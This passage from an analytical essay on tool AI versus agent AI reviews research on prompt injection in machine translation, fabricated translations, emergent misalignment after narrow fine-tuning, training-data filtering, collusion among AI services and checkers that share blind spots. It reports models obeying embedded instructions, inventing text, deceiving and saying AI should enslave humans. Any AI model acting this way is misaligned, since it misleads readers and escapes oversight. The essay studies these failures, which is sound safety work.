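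A translator should also translate any instruction in the source text, not carry it out. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, tested this on the systems at WMT's 2024 conference. They gave the systems questions with an instruction to answer them instead of translating them. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a GPT-4 judge classed as answers.

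| Kind of system | Question alone | Simplest instruction | More elaborate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6 | 46 | 39 |
| Language models tuned for translation | 6 | 26 | 31 |
| Commercial online services | 7 | 14 | 32 |

Specialising helped a lot against the simplest instruction and much less against the elaborate one. The first column suggests that the judge made mistakes, and these systems are two years old. The pattern still counts against Drexler's claim that a translator's focus is a "robust and natural consequence of optimization" for the task. Training on ordinary translations teaches a model to handle ordinary texts, few of which contain instructions to the translator.

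*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models still sometimes refuse to translate, ignore instructions about how to translate, or follow instructions in the source text instead of translating them. The collection has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, but it includes only those on which at least eight of ten automatic translations failed, so it shows that such failures exist but can't show how common they are. Machine Translate lists a test set for refusals, unrequested additions and invented text at the 2026 conference, so other researchers also regard the problem as unsolved.

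Invented text may do more harm than refusal, because the reader often can't detect it. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested language models on material that aid workers might need. In Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with little text online, models often made up the translation of an entire set of medical conversations. Some of the invented passages were racist or violent, or spread false information. Easier tests can miss this problem completely. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that leading models never invented text on older test sets but did so at significant rates on a harder one. The organisers of WMT (2026) also warn that a good average score can hide seriously misleading output.

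No translator in these cases pursued a plan that outlasted the text, so they don't contradict Drexler's prediction about strategic behaviour. But staying within one task is itself a skill, and some models are better at it than others. How much a lapse matters depends on the system the translator is part of. Obeying a stray instruction spoils one translation if the model only shows text to a person, but a model that can also send messages or change files could carry the instruction out.

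### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a model for one task can weaken its other skills. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that it can also make a model misbehave on subjects unrelated to its training, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or the role of AI.

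The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did. In a control experiment, the user explained that the flawed code was for a class on computer security, and the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to act as an assistant who harms people without telling them, and then behaved the same way in other contexts.

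*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The researchers generated 6,000 questions for each subject and trained models on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the eight subjects caused broad misalignment, and more of it than training on the flawed code had. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for developers because subtle errors are the most likely to get past a check of the training data.

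Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but it varies between models. In a replication with GPT-4o, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points in deception and 13.4 points on a general test of misalignment. It also cites earlier work that found no effect from insecure code in one model, Qwen3-32B. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell in all four models it trained on insecure code, two from OpenAI and two much larger Qwen models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that result holds up, some of the problem was already latent in the general model, and a developer could check for it before choosing a base model.

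Passing the usual test, Betley and colleagues' eight questions, is weak evidence that a model is safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets each and compared their scores on those questions with a broader profile of eight behaviours. Training on one set of flawed mathematics answers produced a score of zero on the questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Scores on the questions track the overall amount of change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84, but often don't show what kind of change occurred.

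Mixing in good examples can hide the problem too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations in various proportions. The models looked aligned on the standard questions at every proportion. But they misbehaved when the prompt resembled the coding context of the training data, and more often when the share of insecure code was higher. This is a particular problem for narrow services such as translation, which always work in the context their fine-tuning data came from. A general safety test doesn't reproduce that context, so it can miss the misbehaviour.

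In these experiments the harm came from bad examples, and researchers used models trained on secure code or correct advice as controls. The results therefore don't mean that training on translations makes a model malicious, and a developer with good translations has little to fear from this effect. But developers collect much of their parallel text automatically, and some of it is wrong. The experiments tested code and advice, so they don't show whether subtle mistranslations could cause a broader change, or how many it would take. A misaligned translator could also do harm while translating, by softening a warning or slanting a quotation for a reader who doesn't know the original language.

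### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer could also make a system safer by limiting its knowledge. Drexler thought this could work for some tasks, though not for translation. The approach is most promising for knowledge that few legitimate users need.

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its general model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor.

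The likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that can read a large program, find a mistake and test a repair has most of the skills needed to exploit the mistake, and removing descriptions of attacks leaves those skills in place.

Filtering worked better in experiments on subjects that depend more on particular facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models performed much worse on that subject and no measurably worse on others. The researchers could not restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. This resistance matters for models with published weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone can train them further. However, the models could still use the missing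 information when somebody put it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the protection.

*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and for the largest model it had the same effect as cutting the computing power spent on learning medicine by a factor of about 7,000.

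This helps anyone who wants a general model without one dangerous speciality, but it also shows that the method suits a general translator badly. A system that has never read about medicine can't be trusted to translate a drug leaflet, and one that knows nothing about explosives will struggle to translate a mining contract. The developers of a service for a single field could leave out much more knowledge, as METEO's designers did.

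### Why tools may turn into agents

Even if developers can build safe, bounded tools, they may have reasons to build something else. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. He called this a "tool" as opposed to an "agent". Gwern Branwen (2016) replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would push developers to make their tools more like agents.

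One argument is that AI systems that act on their own will outperform those that only give advice, for two reasons. The first is speed. If a tool recommends stock trades and waits for a person to approve each one, a rival that trades by itself will trade first. The second is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which page to read next, which calculation to run or which of its drafts to revise will usually find better answers than one that has to respond immediately with what it already has. On this view, a developer can't remove the agency and keep all the intelligence, because some of the intelligence comes from choosing what to do.

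Recent translation systems support the second reason. In the 2026 conference programme on Machine Translate, the titles of five of the 26 papers on the general translation task and three of the 13 on terminology describe the systems as agents or agentic. These systems plan, look things up, check drafts and hand work to one another, and thinking mode is a milder form of this behaviour.

Yet all of them stop when the translation is done. Branwen's argument explains why a translation system might take a hundred steps instead of one, but not why anyone would want the system to keep going afterwards or to have goals for what happens to the document next week. The case for agency is much stronger in jobs with no natural end, such as running a business.

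Drexler also answered the argument from speed by distinguishing taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it. A person who must approve each step slows the work down, but people can set its goals and watch its results without delaying it. He also expected competition to put little pressure on companies to hand over strategic decisions to AI. That seems right for choices that a board makes twice a year, but it is less convincing for the many small decisions in between, which can together determine a company's strategy without anyone having chosen it.

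### General capability from limited services

A collection of AI services could be dangerous even if each service is bounded. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of them general, that have different skills and pass work to one another. They call this a "patchwork AGI". Most safety research assumes that general intelligence will first appear in a single system.

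Testing each agent in such a network separately could reveal no problems. One agent searches for information, another writes code, a third translates and a fourth makes payments. The translator doesn't need access to a bank account, but the network as a whole can both translate and make payments. The group from DeepMind proposes controlled markets for agents, in which designers would limit the network's contact with the outside world, record transactions, track each agent's reputation and be able to step in.

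This is close to the last risk on Drexler's list. Since his collection of services can by definition do everything that an AGI could, its safety has to come from how it is organised, and he was optimistic that it could. In his analysis, systems collude most easily when they are few, similar and able to watch one another over many rounds. A designer can instead use many different systems that have different information and no memory of earlier rounds. The designer can also give them opposed jobs, such as proposing plans and finding fault with them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception.

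Checkers built on the same base model may miss the same dangerous outputs. Suppose that each checker misses a dangerous output one time in ten. If three checkers make their mistakes independently, all of them miss it one time in a thousand. If they are fine-tuned copies of one base model with the same blind spot, the second and third may hardly help, leaving the rate near one in ten. Drexler's safeguard depends on diverse checkers, so it would be weaker in the economy Barnett expects, where services share a base model. Buyers of critical systems could insist on checkers built on a different company's base model, though they would pay more and might have only a few to choose from.

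### Proposals to build tools instead

Some researchers want governments and companies to deliberately favor tools. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, set out a plan for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that systems with only one or two of these properties could bring most of the benefits people want from AI. He proposes strict legal liability for systems that combine all three, and a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computation used to train any model.

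Whether a modern translation system passes Aguirre's test depends on what "narrow" means. The system counts as a tool if a regulator judges generality by the product's purpose, but it may not if the regulator judges by what the underlying model could do with a different prompt or interface.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes making AI safer by building it without goals rather than by narrowing its knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by giving probabilities. It could help researchers, and it could also guard other AI systems by blocking any proposed action that it estimated was too likely to cause harm. Because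 it would have extremely broad knowledge but no goals, it has more in common with Drexler's knowledgeable translator than with a specialist in protein folding.

Branwen's argument is an obvious objection to both plans, since a company that accepts such limits could lose to one that doesn't. Aguirre answers that law can change what is profitable, and that countries have a shared interest in not losing control. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would also be easy to misuse as an agent, because a short program could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and carry out the answer. Their design therefore needs safeguards against misuse by its users as well as good training.

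How hard such laws would be to keep depends on how good the permitted tools are. Suppose that breaking the rule would gain a company G, that it has a probability p of being caught, and that the penalty is L. The company has a financial reason to comply only if

pL > G.

G is the value of whatever a forbidden system does better than the best lawful one. In translation it is probably small, because the best specialist systems are only slightly behind general ones and many clients would never notice the difference. Those clients would lose little under a rule in favour of tools, and few people would gain much by breaking it. G could be enormous in mathematics and programming, where general models have moved ahead on the hardest problems. AI companies also need programming to build their next models, so the temptation to break the rule is greatest in the field where safety advocates most want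 restraint.

The best specialized translation models are also built on general models or trained on their outputs. A law that only limited how companies deploy general models would still allow this, but it would also leave in place whatever risk comes from training general models and keeping them in-house. Banning the training of new general models would keep specialized models from improving beyond what the existing general models allow.

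Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ operations falls between these two and is far above what training a translation model takes. Training takes roughly 6 operations per active parameter per token. If Tencent had trained its largest Hy-MT3 model, with 3 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), training would have taken about 5 × 10²³ operations, nearly 2,000 times less than the cap. The general models used as its teachers took more, but a teacher would need to be very large to reach the cap.
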